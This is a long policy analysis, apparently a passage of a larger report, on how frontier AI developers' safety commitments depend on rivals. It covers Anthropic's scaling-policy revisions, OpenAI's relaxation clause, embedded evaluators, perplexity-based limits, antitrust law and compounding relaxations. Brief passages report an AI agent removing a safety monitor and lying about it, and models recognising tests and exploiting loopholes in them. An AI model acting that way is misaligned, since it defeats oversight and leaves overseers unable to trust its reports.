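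Karnofsky, apparently commenting on these commitments, writes that they are meant to signal Anthropic's intentions, and that a robust solution to a coordination problem would need a different mechanism. He thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small. He says Anthropic promised to pause only if it had evidence that its competitors were careful because it is very hard to know what safeguards competitors have. Without that condition, he argues, Anthropic could end up bound to an expensive pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

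That is a fair objection to an open-ended pause, but Anthropic could have made a more limited commitment. It could have promised to remain more careful than a careless rival, as OpenAI had done, or to delay for a fixed period while it tried to find out what the rival was doing. A careful competitor would then have known the minimum to expect from Anthropic in a close race.

One argument is that the gap makes racing less attractive. Under the old pledge, a careless company might have hoped that Anthropic would stop and let it pull ahead, which it can no longer expect. However, the 2024 footnote already allowed Anthropic to respond to a careless rival, and it did not release Anthropic in advance from the duty to prepare stronger safeguards.

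### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

If Anthropic goes ahead with a dangerous model partly because other developers' models are already dangerous, it has to do more than usual. First it has to determine that the industry-wide risk from AI systems like its own is high in absolute terms. Its Risk Report must then cover:

1. what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', now and in the future;
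2. how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk;
3. the benefits, if any, of keeping its models available or making more capable ones;
4. what it has done to warn the public and to press for regulation.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report.

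These procedures are stronger than the ones for OpenAI's clause, which let the chief executive act first and the board only reverse the decision. But they do not limit how much Anthropic may add to the risk, while OpenAI rules out a meaningful increase.

The extra steps may also come too late. They apply only when Anthropic determines that the industry-wide risk is high, and Karnofsky expects a long period in which Anthropic cannot show whether the risk is low or high. During that period, Anthropic could let its competitors' models influence its decisions without having to analyse the competition or ask the Trust. It would still have to report the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

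### Changes from April to July 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months.

- Version 3.1 (2 April) added to Appendix A that its commitments do not rule out pausing in other circumstances. Anthropic wrote that it "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. It described this and the other changes as mostly clarifications.
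- Version 3.2 (29 April) let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. It also required regular briefings for the Trust.
- Version 3.3 (26 May) redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It now concerns models that could take the place of a world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.
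- Version 3.4 (8 July) required Anthropic to disclose when it redacts a public Risk Report. It also reduced the number of staff who must receive a fully unredacted copy, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

The added sentence about pauses matters most when the race is close. It makes clear that having no duty to pause is not a plan to go ahead regardless. But competitors can learn very little about when a pause will happen from a promise to consider one. Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances in which he thinks a lone pause would be right, and says he may turn it into a public one. A public version would probably help competitors more than the added sentence does.

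Two revisions also changed the meaning of "highly capable", on which the duties to delay depend. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), a model qualified if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress was running at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without AI's help. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept the first test but made the second harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI made a significant contribution.

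For example, suppose AI once progressed by 10 units a year without help from AI. Without that help it would now progress by only 5, but it still progresses by 10 because AI does much of the research. Version 3.1 would count this as double the expected rate. Under version 3.4, progress would have to reach 20 a year to count as double. Anthropic's reason is that steady progress may stay steady, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of a rapid acceleration. That is a reasonable definition of acceleration, but it means Anthropic could have a clear lead and rely on AI for much of its research without any duty to delay.

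### Was the old pledge a promise?

Much of the criticism was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and made later coordination between companies and governments harder. He still thought it better to admit this in advance than to break the pledge quietly before a release.

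Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might if others did not make similar commitments. METR's original proposal also had such an exception. He accepts that people easily got the impression that Anthropic had bound itself, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He wants people to judge a revision on its merits, without assuming that loosening a commitment is bad in itself.

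Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum LessWrong, commented on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. Another commenter argued that if Anthropic had meant to follow its policy only if others did the same, it could have written that. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, once told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear. He now says that he was describing what the conditions were, and never claimed that they would not change.

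Both sides have a point. The pledge was conditional from October 2024, but it applied unless a rival was careless, whereas the new duties apply only if every rival is careful. Few readers of the old pledge would have expected that change. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the new policy is better but agrees that many staff, himself included, had made the old one sound firmer than it was, which he calls poor judgement.

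Habryka thinks that the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to drop it, but he still wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI governance at Cambridge, argued that people need to be able to rely on a commitment when circumstances are unfavourable, since that is when keeping it requires a sacrifice.

None of the critics Mowshowitz quotes mentions a rival developer that had held back because of Anthropic's pledge. They describe the people relying on it as mostly employees, recruits and others in the AI safety community. So the change may have reduced competitors' trust in Anthropic less than these arguments suggest, perhaps because competitors had never believed the pledge.

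### Would a lone pause have helped?

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to the change. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a clear promise would have brought public scrutiny. They also thought a pause would have been a credible warning, and they doubt that a Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and goes ahead anyway would have the same effect.

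They became more positive when they compared the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and actually paused, which they had never thought very likely and which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the pledge and later used the footnote, which would have tempted it to claim that its added risk was small. Or it could drop the pledge openly and be more transparent, which they prefer. The temptation to call the added risk small remains, since Anthropic can still justify a model by its marginal risk, but it now needs approval from the board and the Trust when that argument is important.

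Karnofsky thinks a lone pause could be counterproductive at present. If Anthropic paused before it could prove that its models were dangerous, people would see it as alarmist, and its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks a company in the lead is more convincing when it asks everyone to slow down. He does not believe a commitment to pause would make any frontier developer pause alone for long, and he would rather developers admitted this. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also said it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead.

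Mowshowitz worries that this reasoning can excuse almost anything, because there will always be a more careless company to point to. He summarised the new standard as being as responsible as the least responsible major rival. His summary is not quite accurate, because Anthropic has to match its competitors if all of them are careful, and its ASL-3 protections stay in place however careless they are. But he is right that one careless company is enough to cancel the duty to match the careful ones. He has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for a long time at a significant cost.

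Karnofsky believes that governments find it easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz also pointed out that, if so, companies that stop making commitments leave governments with less to require. Williams and Freund similarly argued that a company that blames a collective action problem should lobby harder for rules that would solve it. They recognise that Anthropic does some of this lobbying and that the political climate makes it difficult.

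Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports but worried that, without a clear line at which to stop, danger could increase gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest against a fixed rule that Anthropic must stop as soon as it suspects danger. It is much weaker against less demanding promises. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or spending for the goals in the Roadmap, or board approval for every model above a certain capability. Neither would make Anthropic lose its place at the frontier. In a second post, on the details of version 3.0, Mowshowitz calls flexibility its fundamental design principle, which may explain why Anthropic did not make such promises.

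### Appendix A on the four tests

Appendix A binds Anthropic when its rivals are careful, as a reciprocal commitment should, but only for highly capable models and only if all the relevant rivals are careful. In other cases, Anthropic has to copy a better safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost, but it does not have to delay in the meantime.

Outsiders can hardly check whether the trigger has been met. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in and will have to use its judgement. It also decides whether its own model is highly capable by comparing AI progress with an estimate of what would have happened without AI. A competitor could not reproduce that estimate.

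Appendix A handles limits and reversal better than the 2024 footnote. Anthropic's own plans set a minimum that does not depend on rivals, and its duty to match rivals begins whenever all of them become careful, even if some were careless before. But the minimum is designed for today's models, and Anthropic could change it by revising the policy, though it would have to publish the new version by the day it takes effect.

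Rivals can easily find the commitments, which have their own appendix with "competitors" in the title, but they may be less sure how long the commitments will last. When Anthropic published version 2.2 of its policy in May 2025, the introduction still contained the old pledge, although Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite that February.

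## Can a developer know what safeguards its rivals have, and can a common rule bind them?

OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after confirming that a rival is careless. Anthropic has to match its rivals only if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. Both companies need information that their competitors mostly keep private.

In a post on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's leaders complained of making safety decisions "without knowing" other labs' standards. As an example, they gave a pause in their own training and testing, which they said had put them at a competitive disadvantage. They had a reason to stress what they didn't know, since they were arguing for standards that would bind everyone.

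### What a developer would have to find out

To apply either company's clause properly, a developer would need to know roughly five things about each rival.

| What it needs to know | What is public | What is usually hidden |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival's released models can do | System cards (the test reports that developers publish with a model), outside tests, the model itself | What the model can do with its safeguards off |
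| What its unreleased models can do | Occasional risk reports and announcements | Most test results, and when the next model will be ready |
| How well it prevents misuse | Whether the model refuses dangerous requests | Monitoring of customers, and who gets special access |
| How well it protects models from theft | General descriptions | Weaknesses, and most attempted break-ins |
| How it uses models internally | Incidents it chooses or has to disclose | What its AI agents may do, and who watches them |

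Released models are the easiest to judge, because competitors can test them. Public documents also describe some safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added protections to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But the same researchers found that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer may therefore be wrong about its own model, and it knows much less about its rivals' models.

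Security is harder to judge from outside. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems in 2026. Competitors could not have known about these problems before Anthropic announced them, and they still cannot tell how many remain. Internal use is probably the hardest to judge. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. If OpenAI had not disclosed this, its rivals might never have known.

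It is also easier to show that a developer has been careless than that it has been careful, because a single unprotected model on the internet is enough to show carelessness, while showing care requires looking at everything the developer does. This favours relaxation clauses, which release a developer from a duty when a rival is careless, over reciprocal commitments, which create a duty when rivals are careful.

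Even so, a developer that relies on public evidence could easily accuse the wrong rival. Suppose ten rivals have dangerous models, eight of them protect those models well, and the developer judges each rival correctly 80% of the time. On average it will correctly identify 1.6 of the two careless rivals but also accuse 1.6 of the eight careful ones, so half of its accusations will be wrong. At 95% accuracy, about one accusation in six would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that when most rivals are careful, even fairly good information is not enough to avoid wrong accusations, which can end restraint that would otherwise have continued.

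### Evaluators inside the companies

One remedy is to let outsiders inspect safeguards that competitors cannot see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies should slow down enough for safety work to keep up. As a first step, he wanted them to accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI then made the same commitment.

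By November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz wrote that the companies were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised. Evaluators with that much access would see trade secrets, and arranging it is expensive and annoying for the company. He still thought it was useful for the companies to let evaluators in.

Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, modeled on bank supervision. These evaluators could inform rivals about a company's safeguards only if they were allowed to report what they saw. American bank examiners see a great deal but generally have to keep their findings confidential, and the public relies on the regulator to act on them. If AI evaluators worked the same way, OpenAI would not learn how Anthropic protects its models. It would have to trust an authority to step in if the protection was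 poor, and at present no authority has a general power to do that.

Until a common rule binds developers, evaluators could help rivals most by publishing narrow findings. An evaluator might report that a company monitors all its internal agents, or that it has kept the safeguards it announced, without explaining how. Evaluators would also need to be free to say that a company had refused them access, since readers could otherwise mistake their silence for approval.

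### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* describes it as a four-layer oversight framework that relies mainly on self-regulation. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump would name someone to oversee it. According to Altman, the companies also agreed to set safety standards and best practices.

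The Accord improves on the Seoul commitments in one way, since an outside auditor could give rivals some of the evidence they lack. It also covers Meta and xAI, two companies that a careful developer might worry about. But Trump called it "morally binding", nobody can enforce it in court, and it has no Chinese or European signatories.

The government might still informally punish a company that broke a common rule, and it is an important customer. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Anthropic said the dispute could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes the dispute. In that case, however, the government punished a company for keeping a restriction. Such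 pressure depends on what the president wants, so rivals can't count on it to keep each other careful.

### A limit measured by perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a more specific rule. Developers would agree on common limits for their models and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. His example of sufficient progress was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

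A common limit would simplify what developers have to know about each other. A developer whose commitments depend on its competitors has to decide whether a rival's safeguards are good enough. With a common limit, it mainly needs to know whether the rival's model has crossed that limit and, if so, whether the rival had met the agreed condition.

Pachocki wants to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability *p* to each correct next token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), and a lower score is better. For example, if a model gives 80% to one correct token and 20% to the next, its score is (0.22 + 1.61) / 2, or about 0.92.

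OpenAI published scores for its own models, measured on its internal code. The last column assumes that it used natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Point on OpenAI's scale | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| Models begin to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had set them | about 0.76 | 47% |
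| Pachocki expects further major capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% |

Pachocki does not know what those further capabilities will be, and he expects that by then models will be harder to monitor and more aware of being tested. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

There are several doubts about comparing these scores between companies:

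- Companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 words equally well, with a total of 1,000 when −ln(*p*) is added up. If one company divides the text into 1,250 tokens, its score is 0.80. If the other divides it into 1,600, its score is about 0.63. A limit of 0.70 would stop the second company and not the first.
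- The test text matters. OpenAI used its own code, which outsiders do not have, so they cannot check the scores. If OpenAI published the code, other developers' models might learn it in training, and their scores would improve for that reason alone.
- Perplexity measures only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. It misses later training and the gains from letting a model reason step by step.
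- A company could make its score worse on purpose. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, thought it would be easy to do this with little harm to the abilities the company cares about.

The first doubt is the easiest to answer, because dividing the total by the number of words or characters would give both companies in the example the same score. OpenAI staff replied that an adjustment would not be hard. A third party could deal with much of the second doubt by keeping a secret test text and running every company's model on it.

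The third and more serious problem is that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4's score would probably have allowed most of what OpenAI released in those years. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning raises capabilities without improving the score, which may be why he wants other measurements as well.

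Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives, unless a company sabotages its own score. A company close to a limit might want to do that, so an outside tester would also need to check that the company had handed over the real model.

Stein-Perlman would rather limit companies' computing power or make them wait before they deploy a model. Computing power is easier to check than perplexity, but a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus argues that perplexity captures gains that computing power misses, since much recent progress comes from using the same chips more efficiently. It may be hard to find a measure that is easy to verify and also closely tracks the danger.

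Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI has not said where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. When Pachocki made the proposal, no other developer had publicly agreed to it, and no comparable figures were available from other labs. OpenAI took a risk by publishing its own scores first, since competitors can see from them how far its pretraining has come. Knowing rivals' progress made the race more dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, but a common limit requires that knowledge.

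### A pause that others must join

In its June 2026 report, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic argued for a pause that depends on verification, warning that AI systems might be able to design and train their own successors within two years. Fudan University summarises the proposal as a coordinated slowdown or pause among leading laboratories in several countries, under the same conditions and with effective ways to check compliance. As in its February policy, Anthropic argued that one developer stopping by itself would achieve much less.

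This resembles the reciprocal commitment in Anthropic's policy, but the pause would give each company better evidence because the agreement would include checking. The pause was only a proposal, however, and according to Fudan University's analysis, Anthropic expressed only a vague willingness to take part. Five days later, Anthropic released two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Anthropic cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union inspected the destruction of each other's missiles, as evidence that rivals can verify an agreement. It accepted that AI would be harder. The Fudan analysis gives three main reasons:

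- A company can train a model secretly in a private data centre, and better training methods leave even less for an inspector to find. Some AI work is also moving onto classified military networks.
- Companies update their models every few weeks or months, so the technology could change several times while governments negotiate.
- Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups work on AI, and no agreement could cover them all.

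The first reason seems the strongest. The third matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's proposal concerns well-resourced frontier laboratories, of which there are few. Small groups would matter more if a pause lasted long enough for them to catch up, or if someone stole a frontier model and published it.

Anthropic's motives also drew criticism. It had filed confidentially for a stock market listing three days before the report came out. The industry analyst Holger Mueller asked whether it wanted to freeze the market while it was ahead or gain time for its own development. A pause would protect whoever was leading. That advantage does not make a pause a bad idea, but it gives competitors a reason to refuse unless they are confident that the leader has stopped.

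### Antitrust law

A company that persuaded its rivals to pause might violate antitrust law. Altman told OpenAI's staff in September that he had considered coordinating a voluntary safety pause with rival laboratories, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The main American antitrust statute, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrict competition. An agreement to delay products limits what customers can buy, and the courts have been unwilling to accept safety as an excuse.

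The risk depends largely on what the companies agree to do. They could probably agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, or share research on preventing misuse, with fairly little risk, because they would still compete on price, quality and speed. An agreement not to release new models before March would be much riskier. Pachocki's common limits fall between the two, because they look like a technical standard but would also stop development once companies reached them.

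Unilateral promises carry less antitrust risk because the Sherman Act's rule on restraints of trade requires an agreement. But if two companies published matching clauses and then privately assured each other that they would use them, a court might infer an agreement. The Federal Trade Commission has also treated a company's invitation to a competitor to restrict competition as illegal even when the competitor did not accept. Nobody knows how the agency would treat a clause like Anthropic's about matching rivals' safeguards. The clause covers safeguards rather than prices, which should help, but a delay would also affect output.

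The confidential evidence that Karnofsky would expect Anthropic to offer privately might help a rival decide whether to hold back, but antitrust lawyers worry most about private exchanges between competitors. An independent evaluator who publishes only a conclusion would be safer for both confidentiality and antitrust compliance.

Governments can remove most of the problem by passing laws that require pauses. Congress can also exempt some kinds of cooperation, as it has for some voluntary agreements that the government approves under the Defense Production Act. The White House Accord can't create an exemption, because a president can't suspend a statute by signing an agreement with companies. He could tell the Justice Department not to bring a case, but a later administration could reverse that, and private companies could still sue.

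### What the EU Code and SB 53 do with the clauses

Existing laws on AI neither ban competitor-dependent clauses nor give developers complete freedom to use them.

The European Union's Code of Practice allows some comparison with other models. A developer that signs its safety chapter can skip certain steps, including some outside evaluations, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must have no good reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable, and it must know enough about how that model works and what safeguards it has. A careless rival's model would fail the first condition, and careful rivals usually keep secret the details needed to meet the second, so in practice developers will mostly compare their new models with their own older ones.

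The Code is less clear about whether a developer can argue that its model adds little to a danger others have already created. Developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk, so one could try this argument, but it would have to justify the criteria to the EU's AI Office, which would judge them more strictly than its own chief executive would. Signing the Code is also optional. Meta, whose threshold depends on whether a model poses a unique danger, declined to sign in 2025, although the AI Act still applies to it.

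California's SB 53 measures a large developer's conduct against its own published framework, so a developer that uses an exception written into that framework is probably complying with the law. No court seems to have decided the point. The law does limit the exception in several ways:

- A developer that changes its framework significantly has to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can't add an exception secretly after using it.
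- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it follows its framework. A company that announced a rival's carelessness without a reasonable basis might break this rule, if the announcement also misled people about its own risk.
- When the law defines catastrophic risk, it leaves out information that people can already get in a similar form, but only from sources other than AI models like these. A developer therefore cannot say that its model's instructions for making a weapon pose no such risk because a rival's chatbot gives the same ones.

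The last limit is close to the baseline that Anthropic adopted in 2023 and later dropped, but it affects what counts as a catastrophic risk and lets the developer decide which safeguards are adequate.

Companies can also keep the legal document separate from the voluntary one. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, much as OpenAI has a separate governance framework. Mowshowitz took this as evidence that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and another "for real". A company may also have innocent reasons to separate them, such as not wanting to risk a fine over an ambitious goal. But if the promise to match careful rivals appears only in the voluntary policy, it is less useful to rivals, because California probably cannot fine Anthropic for breaking it unless Anthropic also says something misleading about what it did.

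### Amodei's proposals for a law

Anthropic's chief executive now wants legislation to do what voluntary clauses cannot. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's post, Amodei set out five principles for a law that would apply only to frontier companies. Diario TI describes them in some detail:

1. Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would report serious incidents.
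2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to accept embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its next frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
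5. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds.

Amodei thinks that only a law can secure wide compliance, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because one company that refused to cooperate could endanger the public.

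Under such a law, a regulator with access to every company would judge their safeguards, so a developer would not have to assess its rivals' safeguards before choosing its own. A developer that thought a competitor was careless could complain to the regulator instead of relaxing its own safeguards. Companies could still put relaxation clauses in their policies, but could not use them to go below the legal minimum.

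The waiting period suits a close race because it need not change who is ahead. If one company is four months ahead of another and both have to wait 90 days at the same stage, the first is still four months ahead afterwards. This is much easier for a company to accept than pausing alone. However, a regulator would have to know what each company uses its newest model for, and internal use is the hardest thing to see from outside. The fourth principle would therefore depend heavily on the third.

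The proposal leaves some of the hardest questions open. Amodei gives no values for the thresholds. Mowshowitz supports required risk reports but doesn't see how to specify one that a determined company could not game, and he worries that tests and audits may have no real consequences. He also asks who would audit the reports and decide whether they were good enough.

An American law could not directly bind developers abroad. Amodei would combine such a law with limits on chip exports and on China's remote access to data centres, and with cooperation with China on safety. He opposes a general pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. If the export limits worked less well than he expects, American companies would have the same complaint about Chinese developers that they now have about one another.

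Others object to who is making the proposal or to how far it goes. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should police itself and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. The November proposals partly address this by giving the power to regulators, though a company that helps write the rules can still shape them in its favour. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

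The Democrats' victories in the November midterm elections may improve the prospects for legislation, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). But Trump opposes broad restrictions on AI development. Unless he changes his mind, a law like Amodei's would need a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress to override his veto.

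## Could the clauses lower safeguards across the whole industry?

A relaxation clause allows a developer to lower its safeguards in response to a careless rival. If several developers have such clauses, each one that lowers its safeguards may give the others a reason to lower theirs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised a version of this problem four months before Anthropic added its relaxation clause. The paper warned that if companies took into account the systems they expected from competitors, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to.

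### How one relaxation leads to the next

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards.
2. Developer A calculates that weakening its own safeguards would add little to the danger that already exists, so it weakens them.
3. The total danger is now slightly higher. Developer B counts A's model as part of the existing danger, makes the same calculation from a higher starting point, and weakens its safeguards too.
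4. Because the total has risen again, A can repeat the calculation.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the existing risk is 1 unit and each relaxation may add a tenth of the current total. The total rises to 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33, and more than doubles after eight steps. At every step, the developer can truthfully say that it raised the risk by only a tenth.

| Relaxations so far | Each adds a tenth of the current total | Each adds a tenth of the original unit | All share a limit of a tenth above the original unit |
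|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 2.14 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

A fixed baseline keeps the total at 1.1 only if the limit applies to all developers' additions together. If each developer compares only its own addition with the original unit, eight developers can add 0.8 in total. The 2024 paper recommended stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Absolute terms would prevent the compounding in the second column, but not the steady rise in the third.

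The machine-learning researcher David Krueger made a similar calculation in *marginal risk is bs*. If ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10% that month. He also pointed out that a developer can get around a limit on each increase by taking smaller steps more often, and said he had not seen anyone propose a limit on the rate of increase.

Safeguards could also fall suddenly. In an earlier example, a developer's weakly protected model created a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and each further model added 0.1 points if its safeguards were weak or 0.01 if they were strong. Suppose one of six developers has weak safeguards and the other five have strong ones. The total yearly risk is then 1.05%. If all five relax their safeguards at once, each adds only 0.09 points, but the total rises to 1.5%, an increase of more than 40%.

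These calculations probably exaggerate the problem for some dangers. A commenter on Krueger's post imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone and a 10% chance of having made it safe by then. The first AI built determines the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 89%, compared with 86% if there were only two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points. Krueger agreed that his own estimate had been too simple, since a second disaster makes little difference after the first. But the example also shows a limitation of measuring marginal risk, because the third developer could call its contribution small even though the total risk is 89%.

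### Which conditions would stop it

The developers attached different conditions to their clauses, and only some of these would interrupt the sequence.

| Condition | Whose | Effect on a series of relaxations |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful rise in overall risk | OpenAI | Limits each step, but not the sum, because OpenAI gives no date from which to measure the rise |
| Stay more protective than the rival | OpenAI | Stops the fall near the least careful developer's level, if developers judge each other accurately |
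| Relax only in the same area of capability | OpenAI | Stops it from spreading from one kind of danger to another |
| Fixed baseline for deciding whether a model is dangerous | OpenAI and Anthropic | Ensures that the model still counts as dangerous, but does not settle how well to protect it |
| A minimum that does not depend on rivals | Anthropic, 2026 | Stops Anthropic's own fall, unless it revises the policy |
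| Report the absolute risk | Anthropic, 2026 | Shows that the total is rising, but does not limit it |

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival works well if everyone can measure safeguards accurately. The developer that was careless at the start has no grounds under the clause to go lower, and the others have to stay above it. But suppose two equally careful developers each underestimate the other's safeguards by a tenth, and they take turns lowering their own to just above what they think the other has. After eight moves, the developer that moved last has less than half the protection it started with. OpenAI's requirement to confirm rigorously that a rival lacks comparable safeguards should prevent mistakes this small from triggering the clause, so the risk depends largely on how strictly OpenAI applies that requirement.

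Meta's threshold would not interrupt the sequence. Meta explains in the appendix to its framework that a model reaches the critical level only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each enable the same attack, neither meets that description.

After Google DeepMind dropped its sentence about the rest of the field, it still said that it might adjust the security level for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security. An earlier wording, quoted in the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), allowed a comparison only with models that had "not demonstrably caused or contributed to severe risks". That condition would have stopped developers from successively lowering their safeguards, but only after someone had used one of the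 other models to do serious harm.

Two more companies use baselines that can change. Microsoft considers how much its model adds beyond the tools people already have, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amazon asks whether a model gives people material help beyond "publicly available research or existing tools". Its example of an existing tool is internet search, but the phrase could also cover other AI models.

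### The critics

Much of the public criticism came when OpenAI published its clause in April 2025. In the Fortune article *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) quoted Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, as saying that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" and that companies were racing to build uncontrollable AI despite admitting the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the clause showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governs the company's decisions.

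Neither of them discussed the conditions OpenAI had attached, at least in the remarks Fortune published. They objected to what the clause revealed about OpenAI's priorities, and better conditions would probably not have satisfied them. Other safety experts praised the company for publishing the framework at all.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues at GovAI (2025) examined the argument behind the clauses in more detail in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They generally approve of measuring marginal risk, but found that comparisons with competitors are unusual in other fields. It is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its safety measures because another airline had killed more people. A biology laboratory can sometimes argue that studying a virus adds little risk if others already study it, but it works under strict rules that no competitor can relax.

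If a rival has a weakly protected model, Williams and colleagues argued, lowering one's own safeguards leaves the risk of misuse unchanged only under certain conditions:

- Attackers know about the rival's model. Otherwise they may turn to a better-known one, and weakening its safeguards helps them.
- They can easily switch to it. This is doubtful if the rival's model is an open one that they would have to run themselves.
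- Using two weakly protected models is no more helpful than using one. The researchers thought this unlikely, because models have different strengths.

Accidents are different because they depend on how many people use a model. If a chatbot sometimes encourages suicide or gives dangerous medical advice, a second chatbot with the same fault harms additional people. The case for relaxing safeguards is weakest for accidents and, as an earlier example suggested, for misaligned models.

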